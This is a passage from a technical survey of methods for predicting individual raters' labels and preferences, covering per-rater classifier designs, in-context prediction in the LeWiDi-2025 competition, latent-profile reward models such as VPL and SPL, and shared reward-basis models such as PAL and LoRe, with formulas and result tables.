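The shared layer then predicts a label from the sum. The training loss penalises wrong labels, as before, and also penalises long rater vectors. A third term pulls together the vectors of raters who gave the same text the same label and pushes apart those of raters who disagreed.

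The penalty on length helps with occasional raters. A few labels are too little evidence to move a rater's vector far from zero, where the prediction is the same as for an average rater. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and Xu and Jurgens conclude that the most successful models in this field use some form of it. On the tweets judged by 819 people, AART's average score per rater was 69.7, compared with 61.9 for separate heads and 66.8 for the majority model. AART also had the highest per-rater average on an irony dataset and a toxicity dataset. When the researchers scored all the irony judgments together, separate heads did slightly better than AART, at 66.8 to 66.2. Each of the 74 irony raters had given about 192 labels, so no head lacked data.

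Adding the vectors has a drawback. If the final layer is linear, with weights $W$ and $b$, its raw scores are

$$W\big(e(x_i) + f(a_j)\big) + b = W e(x_i) + b + W f(a_j).$$

The last term is the same for every text. The rater's vector can therefore make a label more or less likely for all texts, but it cannot make the rater strict about one topic and lenient about another, even though people often differ in this way on value-laden questions. Suppose an average rater would call a tweet offensive with probability 0.62, a raw-score gap of 0.5. A lenient rater whose vector lowers every gap by 1 would call it offensive with probability 0.38, and the gap would fall by the same amount for a racist joke as for a swear word.

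The remedy is to let the rater's vector interact with the text. The model in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) adds two vectors to the text's vector, with weights that depend on the text. One represents the rater, and the other is the average of vectors for the labels the rater gave to other examples. During training, this average leaves out the current example's label because the model has to predict it. Jury learning also combines the text with rater vectors, and adds vectors for groups.

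A simpler method is to invent a new word for each rater and append it to the text. The encoder processes this word with the text, so the word's effect can vary with the content. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) calls the word a user token and compares this method with other designs on seven datasets. A model with user tokens predicted individual labels better than a text-only model on all seven, raising macro F1 by between 0.4 points (misogyny in Arabic tweets) and 9.0 points (hate speech about Brexit).

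One of the seven datasets is close to moral judgment. It contains verdicts from 2,500 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The text-only model scored 53.3, and the model with a user token scored 58.5. Sarumi and colleagues raised this to 60.4 by adding a second token, which started from the average vectors of the texts that had received each verdict from that user. The second token helped on the three datasets where raters agreed most, and made little difference or hurt slightly on the others.

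The multi-task model did worse than the user-token model on all seven datasets, including the hate-speech and emotion data on which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had tested it. But Sarumi and colleagues built the multi-task model on BERT and the English versions of the other models on a different encoder, which may explain some of the gap.

Larger changes to the model allow more complex differences between raters but take more storage. A developer could give each rater an adapter, a small correction to the encoder's weights. The smallest useful correction to a table of 768 by 768 weights takes a few thousand numbers, and an encoder has many such tables. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, avoid storing one adapter per rater by training a second network, a hypernetwork, that generates the adapter from the rater's vector. It performed about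 as well as the existing vector models with far fewer trainable numbers. Under some training settings, however, it learned only to predict the most common label.

### Past judgments in the prompt

A large language model can imitate a rater from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Sorensen and Choi used this method in Opt-ICL, which won both tasks of the LeWiDi-2025 competition. Opt-ICL runs on a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

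They first trained the model on more than 40 datasets that contain human disagreement or other kinds of uncertainty. Every example began with a description of the task, followed by alternating inputs and answers. The training loss counted only the answers, so the model learned to predict people's responses rather than the texts they were responding to.

They then tuned the model on each competition dataset separately. Each training prompt contained judgments from a single rater, so the model was trained to infer each rater's habits from examples.

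Opt-ICL predicts a rater's judgment of a new text from a prompt containing, in order, the task description, the rater's demographics, a random selection of the rater's earlier judgments and the new text. Sorensen and Choi limited prompts to 3,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which left room for an average of 16 earlier judgments on irony, 29 on sarcasm, 35 on paraphrase and 29 on inference.

The model returns a probability for each possible label, and the system turns these into a single prediction. For yes-or-no labels, it picks the more probable one. For scales, it picks the median, which minimises the expected distance from the rater's true score. Suppose the probabilities of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. Guessing the most probable score, 1, would be wrong by 1.35 points on average, compared with 1.15 for the median, 2.

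The runner-up, described by Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave GPT-4o ten of the rater's own judgments instead of training a model. They chose either the judgments of texts most similar to the new one or a sample that preserved the proportions in which the rater used each label. Neither method was consistently better at predicting individual labels. The choice of language model mattered more on the irony data, which cover nine languages. GPT-4o was wrong on about 30% of labels, but Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B were wrong on 38–40%, which is worse than always guessing the most common label.

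*twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Thin, 2025) took third place with a much smaller fine-tuned model. It turned each judgment into a text-rater pair, encoded the text and the rater separately, and joined them before the final BERT-based classification.

### The competition results

The table shows the error in predicting each rater's judgments, so lower is better. For irony, the error is the share of wrong labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's score, divided by the scale's range. For inference, it is the error rate averaged over three yes-or-no labels. Leonardelli and colleagues report the results for the full systems and the constant guess, and Sorensen and Choi report those for Opt-ICL with parts removed.

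| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| – without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| – with only one example | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| – without tuning on the dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| – without general post-training | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
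| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

The rater's own judgments were much more useful than demographics. Cutting the examples to one raised the error on all four datasets, while removing age, gender and similar details made a statistically significant difference only on the irony dataset, where the difference was small. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) may help explain why several examples are needed. In a test on the inference dataset, a classifier was much better at identifying which of the four raters had produced the annotations when it received them in groups than one at a time.

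The paraphrase result also shows that training on a rater's labels does not replace including those labels in the prompt. On that dataset the prompt included a code identifying the rater, so the model could in principle have learned each person's habits during tuning, but its error still nearly doubled when the prompt contained only one example.

Tuning on the dataset mattered most for irony and sarcasm, which have hundreds of raters and tens of thousands of judgments. Without it, Opt-ICL did no better on irony than a constant guess. Some of the benefit may have little to do with individual raters, since tuning also teaches the model what these texts look like and how an average rater labels them.

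In-context prediction is slow. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor to predict 18,693 irony judgments, or about 4.5 seconds each. At that rate, a jury of twelve modelled raters would need nearly a minute per comment. Sorensen and Choi note that they had not optimised for speed and that reusing the processed part of each prompt would help. A multi-head model encodes a text once and then needs only a small calculation per rater. Opt-ICL also ignores judgments that don't fit in the prompt, so it used only about one in eight of the roughly 120 training judgments from each irony rater. Sorensen and Choi chose the 3,000-token limit, and longer prompts might do better.

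### How small the gain on irony was

Always guessing "not ironic" would be wrong on 31.6% of the individual irony labels, and the winning system was wrong on 28.9%. No other team beat the constant guess by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters may have made the task difficult. The gain on sarcasm was much larger, with the average error falling from about 1.2 points to 0.8 on the six-point scale.

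Some of the remaining irony error may be impossible to remove, because raters are inconsistent. Nobody has reported self-agreement for these raters, but Xu and Jurgens cite *Consistency is Key* as finding that people change their answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that held for irony, the earlier formula would put the lowest possible error between about 15% and 25%, and the winner would have achieved between a sixth and two-fifths of the possible improvement on the constant guess. Even at two-fifths, the predictions would miss most of what distinguishes one rater's sense of irony from another's.

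### Why a small model won with four raters

On paraphrase and inference, twinhter beat both larger language models by a wide margin. These datasets have only four raters, each with about 350 to 400 training labels. Fine-tuning can use all of these labels, whereas Opt-ICL's prompts held 35 for paraphrase and 29 for inference. The same four people judged every text, so the training data also contain direct comparisons between all the raters. Tuning did not significantly improve Opt-ICL here, perhaps because there were only about 400 texts to learn from and Sorensen and Choi had not adjusted the training settings for small datasets.

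The amount of data per rater cannot be the whole explanation, because another small fine-tuned model, which relied on demographics, did no better than a constant guess on inference. The raters in these two datasets also explained their labels, and Leonardelli and colleagues report that all three leading teams used the explanations. For DeMeVa, adding them to the examples of past judgments reduced the error only slightly. Nguyen and Thin modified the text to reflect a rater's perspective where such information was available. If this included the explanation of the judgment the model had to predict, it would have revealed much of the answer, and a deployed system would have no such explanation. The test sets were also small, at 50 texts each. The results support fine-tuning when a few raters have each labelled hundreds of texts, but the size of its lead may differ in other settings.

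### Matching the design to the data

Per-rater modelling may not be worth the effort if a developer only needs the majority label. Mokhberian and colleagues found that majority training, separate heads and AART predicted majority labels about equally well.

For a panel of up to about 20 people with hundreds or thousands of labels each, separate heads are a reasonable choice because they take little compute to run and can represent differences that depend on the topic. The developer should count examples of the rarest label rather than total labels, and should try a user token, which did better in the comparison by Sarumi and colleagues.

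Vectors are safer when there are hundreds or thousands of raters with a few dozen labels each, because the model can fall back on the average rater where it has little data. Clusters are an alternative if raters have labeled many of the same items but contributed very different numbers of labels, provided that the developer needs the views of broad groups rather than individuals.

In-context prediction suits panels that keep changing, since a new rater needs only a set of examples rather than a new head or vector. However, every rater in the LeWiDi test data also appeared in training, so those results don't show how well the method works for new raters. In-context prediction also suits cases where raters have explained their judgments, as long as there are few enough predictions to make the long prompts practical.

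Whichever design the developer chooses, more labels per rater are likely to help. In about 3,000 experiments on subsets of their data, Sarumi and colleagues found that the number of labels per rater predicted the benefit of per-rater modelling better than the number of raters or texts did. On most datasets, the benefit levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per person. A developer who can collect 36,000 judgments might therefore do better to get 200 from each of 180 people than to divide them among 104 people or 1,800.

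## Inferring a latent profile from a rater's comparisons

A model that learns a separate vector for each rater can't predict a new rater's judgments until a developer trains a vector for that person. Latent-profile models avoid this step by adding a second network, the encoder, which computes a vector $z$ from a handful of the rater's comparisons. The numbers in $z$ take on whatever meaning helps the model predict further choices, rather than one the developer chose beforehand.

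### From comparisons to a conditioned reward

Poddar and colleagues call their version Variational Preference Learning (VPL), and researchers usually compare later methods with it. Suppose a rater has made eight comparisons and the model has to score a new response.

1. A pretrained language model converts each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. For each comparison, a small network combines the lists for the chosen and rejected responses into one.
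3. An attention layer merges the eight results into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the profile. The profile has 512 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the language model.
4. The model draws $z$ at random from normal distributions with those means and standard deviations.
5. A final network takes the new response's list with $z$ attached and returns a reward $r(x, y, z)$.

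The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to this rater alone:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(x, A, z) - r(x, B, z)\big)$$

As with learned rater vectors, $z$ has to interact with the response, because a bonus $g(z)$ added to every reward would cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. The formula in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) has a related problem, because it adjusts the scores of options A and B by amounts that depend only on $z$. These adjustments can represent a habit of picking the first option, but not a preference for a certain kind of answer.

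The encoder outputs a distribution because a few comparisons leave the rater's profile uncertain. The distribution should be wide when a rater's choices fit several profiles, and a developer can use its width to decide what to ask next. A rater's choice on a contested pair may show which profile fits, while a pair on which everyone agrees reveals nothing about the rater. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions when they chose the most informative ones.

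### The two terms of the training objective

To train the model directly, a developer would have to average the probability of each choice over every possible profile, which is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximises a substitute. If $C_i$ is the set of comparisons from rater $i$ that the encoder receives, and $q(z \mid C_i)$ is the distribution it outputs, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_i)}\big[\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

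The first term is the ordinary reward-model objective, averaged over draws of $z$. It trains the encoder and the reward network together, since the prediction improves only if the encoder's output contains useful information about the rater.

The second term is a penalty on profiles that stray from a common starting distribution $p(z)$, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each number in the profile, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is

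$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

The penalty is 0 when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, 2 when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 2.3 when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. It therefore penalises the encoder for placing a rater far from the centre and for being certain about that placement. Without it, the encoder could place each training rater in an isolated spot, and a new rater might land in a gap where the reward network was never trained.

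Poddar and colleagues also found that on larger datasets they had to show the model each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the rater's other comparisons.

### Why reward scales drift between raters

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so a latent-profile model can add a different constant to its rewards for each $z$. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, rewards of 100 and 50 for two responses fit the same choices as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

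The gaps can also drift during training. If a rater always picks the more detailed answer, a gap of 5 predicts the choice with probability 0.993 and a gap of 10 with probability 0.99995. Larger gaps always fit such a rater slightly better, so their size depends on how consistent the rater is and how long training lasts. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the rater cares more. Adding up the raw rewards of several modelled raters could therefore let the one with the largest scale decide the result.

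VPL's remedy is to replace each raw reward with the response's average chance of beating a set of comparison responses $S$, according to the same rater:

$$\tilde r(A, z) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{B \in S} P(A \succ B \mid z)$$

This is the Borda count from the pooled model, calculated for a single rater. The table applies it to three hypothetical raters, where $S$ contains A, B and C, and each response is assigned a 0.5 chance of beating itself.

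| Rater | Raw rewards for A, B, C | Scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, −2 | 0.79, 0.50, 0.21 |
| Second | 12, 10, 8 | 0.79, 0.50, 0.21 |
| Third | 20, 0, −20 | 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 |

Scaling removes the second rater's constant and shrinks the third rater's gaps, which were ten times larger than the first's, to nearly the same size. But the result depends on $S$. Adding many terrible responses to $S$ would push the scores of all the decent ones close together near the top. Scaling also doesn't recover how strongly people feel.

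In a simulated maze where raters wanted a robot to reach different places, the robot succeeded more often with scaled rewards than with raw rewards or two simpler corrections. Poddar and colleagues did not test scaling on chatbots, and their language experiments measured only how often the reward model predicted the right choice.

### Large gains with simulated raters

The table gives the percentage of choices that the models predicted correctly, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

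| Dataset | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, contested pairs only | 63.3 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two raters | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four raters | 53.5 | 61.5 |

With the larger Llama 2 7B, VPL scored 76.4 on the two-rater UltraFeedback task and the pooled model 47.2.

All of these raters are simulated. In Pets, two groups choose between sentences about animals. Both groups like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which each response has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each rater uses one of these scores and always picks the response that scores higher on it.

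For the two-rater version, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the raters agreed or had no preference. The two raters gave opposite answers on all of the roughly 4,000 remaining pairs, so a pooled model could hardly beat chance, and a single answer was enough, in principle, to identify the rater. The encoder's comparisons came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs, or 16 for Llama, so the encoder could have learned to recognise the raters by their answers to those particular pairs. Poddar and colleagues liken the pool to a standard survey for new users and list it as a limitation.

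The UltraFeedback experiments also used $\beta = 0$, which switched off the penalty term. The results therefore show that conditioning a reward on a rater's comparisons can work, but they provide little evidence for the full objective.

VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers that the encoder received. When all the data came from one simulated rater, VPL scored 77.2 and the pooled model 77.0, so inferring a profile did not hurt performance when there was no disagreement to learn.

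### When the model ignores the profile

The encoder can reduce the penalty term to zero by outputting $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every rater, which makes $z$ random noise. The reward network then learns to ignore $z$, leaving a pooled model. This is called posterior collapse, a familiar problem in other models with the same kind of objective. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was the first paper to report it in preference learning.

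They suggest two causes. Text comparisons are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, so early in training $z$ is unreliable. Meanwhile, the reward network can already predict many choices from the full prompt and response without $z$.

To detect collapse, Kim and Kim counted active units, the numbers in the profile whose mean varies noticeably between raters. The table shows their results with Llama 3.1 8B on their versions of the UltraFeedback tasks. SPL is their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning.

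| Method | Two raters: accuracy | Active units | Four raters: accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four raters, VPL collapsed completely and did no better than the pooled model. This happened at all three values of the penalty weight $\beta$ tested, the smallest of which was $3 \times 10^{-7}$, so lowering $\beta$ does not reliably prevent collapse.

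With two raters, 91% of VPL's units were active and the profiles differed between raters, but VPL was still only as accurate as the pooled model. The pooled model scored far above chance, which suggests that Kim and Kim's version includes many pairs on which the simulated raters agree. Much of VPL's 25-point lead in the original experiment may therefore come from removing such pairs.

### Fictitious raters with reversed preferences

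Kim and Kim looked for a pattern that distinguishes working encoders from collapsed ones. For each rater, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair to simulate a rater with opposite tastes, then gave the swapped comparisons to the encoder. A collapsed encoder produced the same distribution as before. In a working encoder on the Pets data, the means changed sign ($\mu_{\text{swap}} \approx -\mu$) and the spreads stayed the same.

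SPL trains the encoder to produce this mirror image. With $\ell = \ln \sigma^2$, it adds a small multiple of the following loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first part is therefore zero when the means are exactly opposed, and the second part is zero when the log-variances point the same way. Kim and Kim set $\eta$ to 0.1, which gives the means most of the weight. An encoder that ignores the choices can't bring the first part to zero, because it gives the real and fictitious raters the same mean.

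SPL makes two other changes. It passes $z$ through a series of transformations that can turn the normal distribution into a more complicated shape, such as one with several peaks. These transformations separate information that reverses under the swap from information that doesn't. SPL also uses $z$ to rescale and shift the numbers that represent the response, whereas VPL only attaches $z$ to them.

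On the four-rater task, SPL raised accuracy by about five points over VPL and added less than 1% to computing time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the model still collapsed with only the mirror loss, scoring 57.2%, while the other two changes without it reached 62.1%, almost the same as the full method. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, however, removing the mirror loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. The benefit was smaller when the encoder received only two to four comparisons per rater, with SPL scoring 58.1% and the pooled model 56.9%. The raters were again simulated and chose by scores that GPT-4 had assigned.

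### Swapping profiles between raters

Since active units can be misleading, a builder should also test whether the profiles affect predictions. For each rater, the builder sets aside some comparisons, infers $z$ from the others, and predicts the set-aside choices twice, once with the rater's own $z$ and once with the $z$ of another random rater.

| Result of the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
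| Predictions barely change | The model has collapsed |
| Predictions change, but accuracy doesn't | Profiles differ in ways unrelated to preferences |
| Accuracy falls | Profiles contain information about the rater |

Suppose accuracy is 64% with a rater's own profile, 57% with someone else's and 60% for a pooled model. The rater's own profile then improves accuracy by four percentage points over the pooled model. The seven-point gap between the two profiles overstates this benefit, because the wrong profile lowers accuracy below the pooled model's and a builder would never use it deliberately.

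Kim and Kim ran a similar check by replacing $z$ with random noise. On the data where VPL collapsed, this barely changed the probability that VPL assigned to the observed choices.

The builder should report the result separately for contested pairs, because swapping profiles shouldn't matter where everyone agrees. Setting aside whole conversations is safer than setting aside single comparisons, because otherwise a profile could appear to capture a person's values when it has only picked up the topic they were discussing. If the panel is small or like-minded, reversing a rater's own comparisons is a useful alternative to borrowing another rater's profile.

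### Raters as mixtures of prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, restrict the profile much more tightly. Their starting point is the ideal point model from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. PAL learns the space and $K$ prototype points from all the raters' comparisons. It then places rater $i$ at a weighted average of the prototypes:

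$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1$$

Suppose detail is the only dimension, with one prototype at 0 and the other at 4. A rater with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal point of 3. An answer at 1 has a squared distance of 4 from that point, and an answer at 4 has a squared distance of 1. Under the logistic function, the probability that the rater picks the more detailed answer is $\sigma(4 - 1) \approx 0.95$. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since someone may want a short recipe but a thorough explanation of a diagnosis.

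A new rater needs only $K$ weights. Because the weights add up to 1, two prototypes leave a single unknown number, and a few comparisons can be enough to estimate it while the rest of the model stays fixed. VPL has no such fitting step for new raters, but its encoder has to learn to turn comparisons into hundreds of numbers.

However, PAL can't represent anyone outside the range of its prototypes. In the example, a rater whose ideal is 6 would prefer an answer at 7 to one at 4. The nearest position available to the model is 4, so it would predict the opposite choice with near certainty. Adding prototypes widens the range, but Chen and colleagues found that new raters then have to supply more comparisons. In their simulations, several prototypes could do worse than one when there were too few comparisons per rater.

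*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, reports the method's most impressive language result. With ten comparisons from each new rater, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 55.3% for an earlier personalised method. But the choices followed summary length, with a majority group preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones, so two prototypes fit the population perfectly.

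Chen and colleagues had earlier tested PAL on human raters' actual choices between such summaries. For raters in the training data, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They point out that these raters followed strict guidelines, and that the data collectors kept only raters who agreed with them often enough. Adding prototypes may therefore have helped so little because the data contain little disagreement.

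### Results with real disagreement

PRISM is a better test because its participants discussed contested topics and did not share a rubric. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) selected PRISM comparisons likely to divide people and tested several methods on raters absent from training. With Llama 3.1 8B, VPL correctly predicted 58.2% of choices and PAL 54.2%, compared with 64.3% for a pooled model.

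The pooled model had an advantage because it also trained on the comparisons that Ryan and colleagues had filtered out for the other methods, so the result doesn't show that profiles are useless. Still, a developer with a large pool of ordinary comparisons should not expect a latent profile learned from a small part of that pool to do better. The encoder also had little data on each rater. Half of the raters had 22 or fewer usable pairs, typically from about five conversations.

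Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, try to combine the strengths of VPL and PAL. They object that VPL infers each rater's profile in isolation and that PAL doesn't measure the uncertainty in a rater's position. Their encoder outputs a distribution for each rater, as VPL's does, which is then compared with a small set of distributions that all raters share. The closer the match, the more weight the corresponding shared reward function gets. This method predicted choices better than VPL, PAL and a pooled model on three datasets, including PRISM.

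## Building each rater's reward from shared reward functions

A simpler family of methods than that of Lee and colleagues drops the encoder and stores $K$ weights per person, one for each shared reward function:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, f_k(x, y)$$

Here $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the shared functions, which researchers call a reward basis, and $w_{ik}$ is how much function $k$ counts for rater $i$. Training finds the functions from the raters' choices, without anyone naming them in advance. One might respond to detail and another to warmth.

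Suppose there are two reward functions. Answer A scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and answer B scores 0 and 1. A rater with weights (0.2, 0.8) gives A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 0.8, so under the Bradley-Terry model this rater prefers A with probability $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$. For a rater with weights (0.7, 0.3), the rewards are 1.4 and 0.3, and the probability of preferring A is $\sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$. One rater's comparisons also improve the model of the other, as with a shared text encoder.

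### Learning the functions and the weights together

The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a table of users and films by assuming that a few hidden factors explain everyone's tastes. A table of raters and chatbot answers would need a column for every possible answer, so *LoRe* (low-rank reward modeling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the columns with functions that can score any text. It uses an existing reward model that represents each prompt and response as 4,096 numbers, and each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers.

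Training looks for the functions and weights that make all the observed choices most probable:

$$\prod_i \;\prod_{(x,\, y^+,\, y^-) \in D_i} \sigma\Big(\sum_{k} w_{ik}\big(f_k(x, y^+) - f_k(x, y^-)\big)\Big)$$

$D_i$ is the set of comparisons from rater $i$, where the rater chose $y^+$ over $y^-$ in each. In practice, LoRe averages the loss within each rater before adding up the raters, so a rater with 500 comparisons counts no more than one with 50.

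A developer fits the reward functions once, using the whole panel's judgments, and fits a separate set of weights for each rater. With ten functions and 643 raters, LoRe has 40,960 shared parameters and 6,430 weights, while the version of VPL that Bose and colleagues tested had about 2.4 million trainable parameters.

The likelihood doesn't determine the functions uniquely. Predictions stay the same if $f_1$ doubles and everyone's weight on it halves, and also under many other ways of mixing the functions. A large weight therefore isn't evidence that a rater holds a particular value. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that this freedom also makes training unstable, because either the functions or the weights tend to grow very large. The result can also depend on training's random starting values.

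To remedy this, they first arrange the choices in a table of raters and answer pairs, and use singular value decomposition to find the $K$ patterns that best reproduce it. They then train from these patterns by maximising the likelihood, with a penalty on large weights. Results varied more between training runs when they left out either the starting patterns or the penalty.

The table is useful only if many raters have judged the same pairs. PRISM has little such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate different users and added their choices, which gave 50 judgments per prompt. Bose and colleagues fitted LoRe to only the human choices in PRISM.

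### Negative weights and the number of functions

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a rater's rewards can't grow merely because the weights do. This limits the drift in scale that affects VPL. But in the example above, it also keeps the probability of preferring A between 0.27 (all the weight on the second function) and 0.88 (all the weight on the first). A rater who dislikes whatever the first function measures might have weights of (−0.5, 1) and prefer A with probability 0.12. LoRe could represent this rater only by learning another function that rewards the opposite of what the first one does.

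If weights must add up to 1, they can't reflect differences in consistency between raters with the same tastes. The more consistent rater has larger reward gaps and so needs larger weights. Shenfeld and colleagues leave the weights unrestricted, and Freedman, who uses these rewards as jurors in a voting system, also allows negative weights.

LoRe with one function is a pooled model, but if it has too many, it can treat the raters almost independently, and a new rater has to supply more comparisons. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 functions and kept the number that gave the best predictions on a separate validation set. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six functions on their extended version of PRISM, with 40 comparisons from each new rater. The strength of the patterns in the initial table fell off at about the same number, so a developer may be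 able to use that table to choose $K$ before training.

Cai and colleagues used only two reward functions in Meta Reward Modeling and found that adding more made no noticeable difference on PRISM. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) needed at least 32 functions for simulated raters who differed in 13 independent ways. A few functions may be enough on PRISM because people's preferences differ in only a few ways, or because a few comparisons per person are too little data to reveal more.

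### Fitting the weights of a new rater

Few-shot adaptation means fitting a model to a new rater from a handful of judgments. The developer keeps the shared functions fixed and finds the weights that make the new rater's choices most probable. This is logistic regression, so it avoids the poor local optima where the joint training can get stuck.

In the two-function example, the new rater's weights are $w$ and $1 - w$, so the model's reward gap between A and B is $2w - (1 - w) = 3w - 1$. The rater picks A over B, and a larger $w$ always makes this choice more probable, so after one answer the best fit is the extreme value $w = 1$.

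The next pair is C, which scores (1, 0), and D, which scores (0, 2), and the rater picks D. The gap in favour of D is $2(1 - w) - w = 2 - 3w$, so the probability of both choices is

$$\sigma(3w - 1)\,\sigma(2 - 3w),$$

which is highest when the two gaps are equal, at $w = 0.5$. But the evidence is weak. The probability of the two choices is 0.39 at $w = 0.5$, 0.36 at $w = 0.7$ and 0.32 at $w = 0.2$. The standard error of $w$ is roughly 0.5 after two comparisons of this kind, 0.22 after ten and 0.15 after twenty. With more functions there are more weights to estimate from the same answers.

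A penalty on large weights prevents extreme estimates. Freedman used one to fit simulated raters from 20 comparisons each, and the fitted rewards ordered 86–91% of answer pairs correctly. But the fit started from the true shared functions, which a developer would have to learn.

As with VPL, choosing informative questions helps. If one answer scores (1, 1) and the other (0, 0), the gap is 1 for every value of $w$, so the rater's choice gives no information about $w$. Shenfeld and colleagues ask about the pair whose predicted gap varies most across the weights that are still plausible. With simulated raters, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

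Cai and colleagues instead train the model to adapt well. For each training rater, Meta Reward Modeling repeats the following steps:

1. It copies a set of starting weights that all raters share.
2. It adjusts the copy slightly, using 10% of the rater's comparisons.
3. It measures how well the adjusted weights predict the other 90%.
4. It changes the starting weights and the shared functions to improve that result.

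The estimate for a new rater then starts from these weights and moves only a short distance, so one unusual answer can't push it to an extreme. Training also gives more influence to raters whose choices the adjusted weights predict badly. The multiplier is 0.73 for a rater whose loss is 0.5 above a threshold and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it.

### Results with simulated raters

Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 new raters by mixing ten existing reward models in random proportions. Given nine comparisons from each rater, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of choices when most raters followed a single reward model closely, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. When the raters were more alike, LoRe scored 96.1% and the pooled model 93.1%. These raters fit LoRe's assumptions exactly, since their true rewards are weighted sums of shared functions.

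The raters in Barreto and colleagues' study also fit the assumption. Each rater liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and the model had to learn the features from the raters' choices. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance.

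Barreto and colleagues also retrained only the final layer of an ordinary pooled model on the ten comparisons, which brought no improvement. They conclude that pooled models don't learn the features on which people differ. Another possible explanation is that ten comparisons are too few to set the final layer's weights, which far outnumber those their own model fits for each rater.

In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as raters and trained on the judgments of all but one. After 50 comparisons from the held-out rater, their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. They had first removed every pair on which fewer than three raters disagreed with the majority, so the result applies only to contested pairs.

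Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether the adapted rewards led to better answers. A language model simulated raters with preferences such as short or formal answers, and compared personalised answers with ordinary ones. With 5, 10 and 20 comparisons from a new rater, the personalised answers won 77%, 83% and 85% of the time, while VPL's answers won 78%, 80% and 80%. The fitted weights therefore did better than VPL only with 10 and 20 comparisons.

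### Results with human raters

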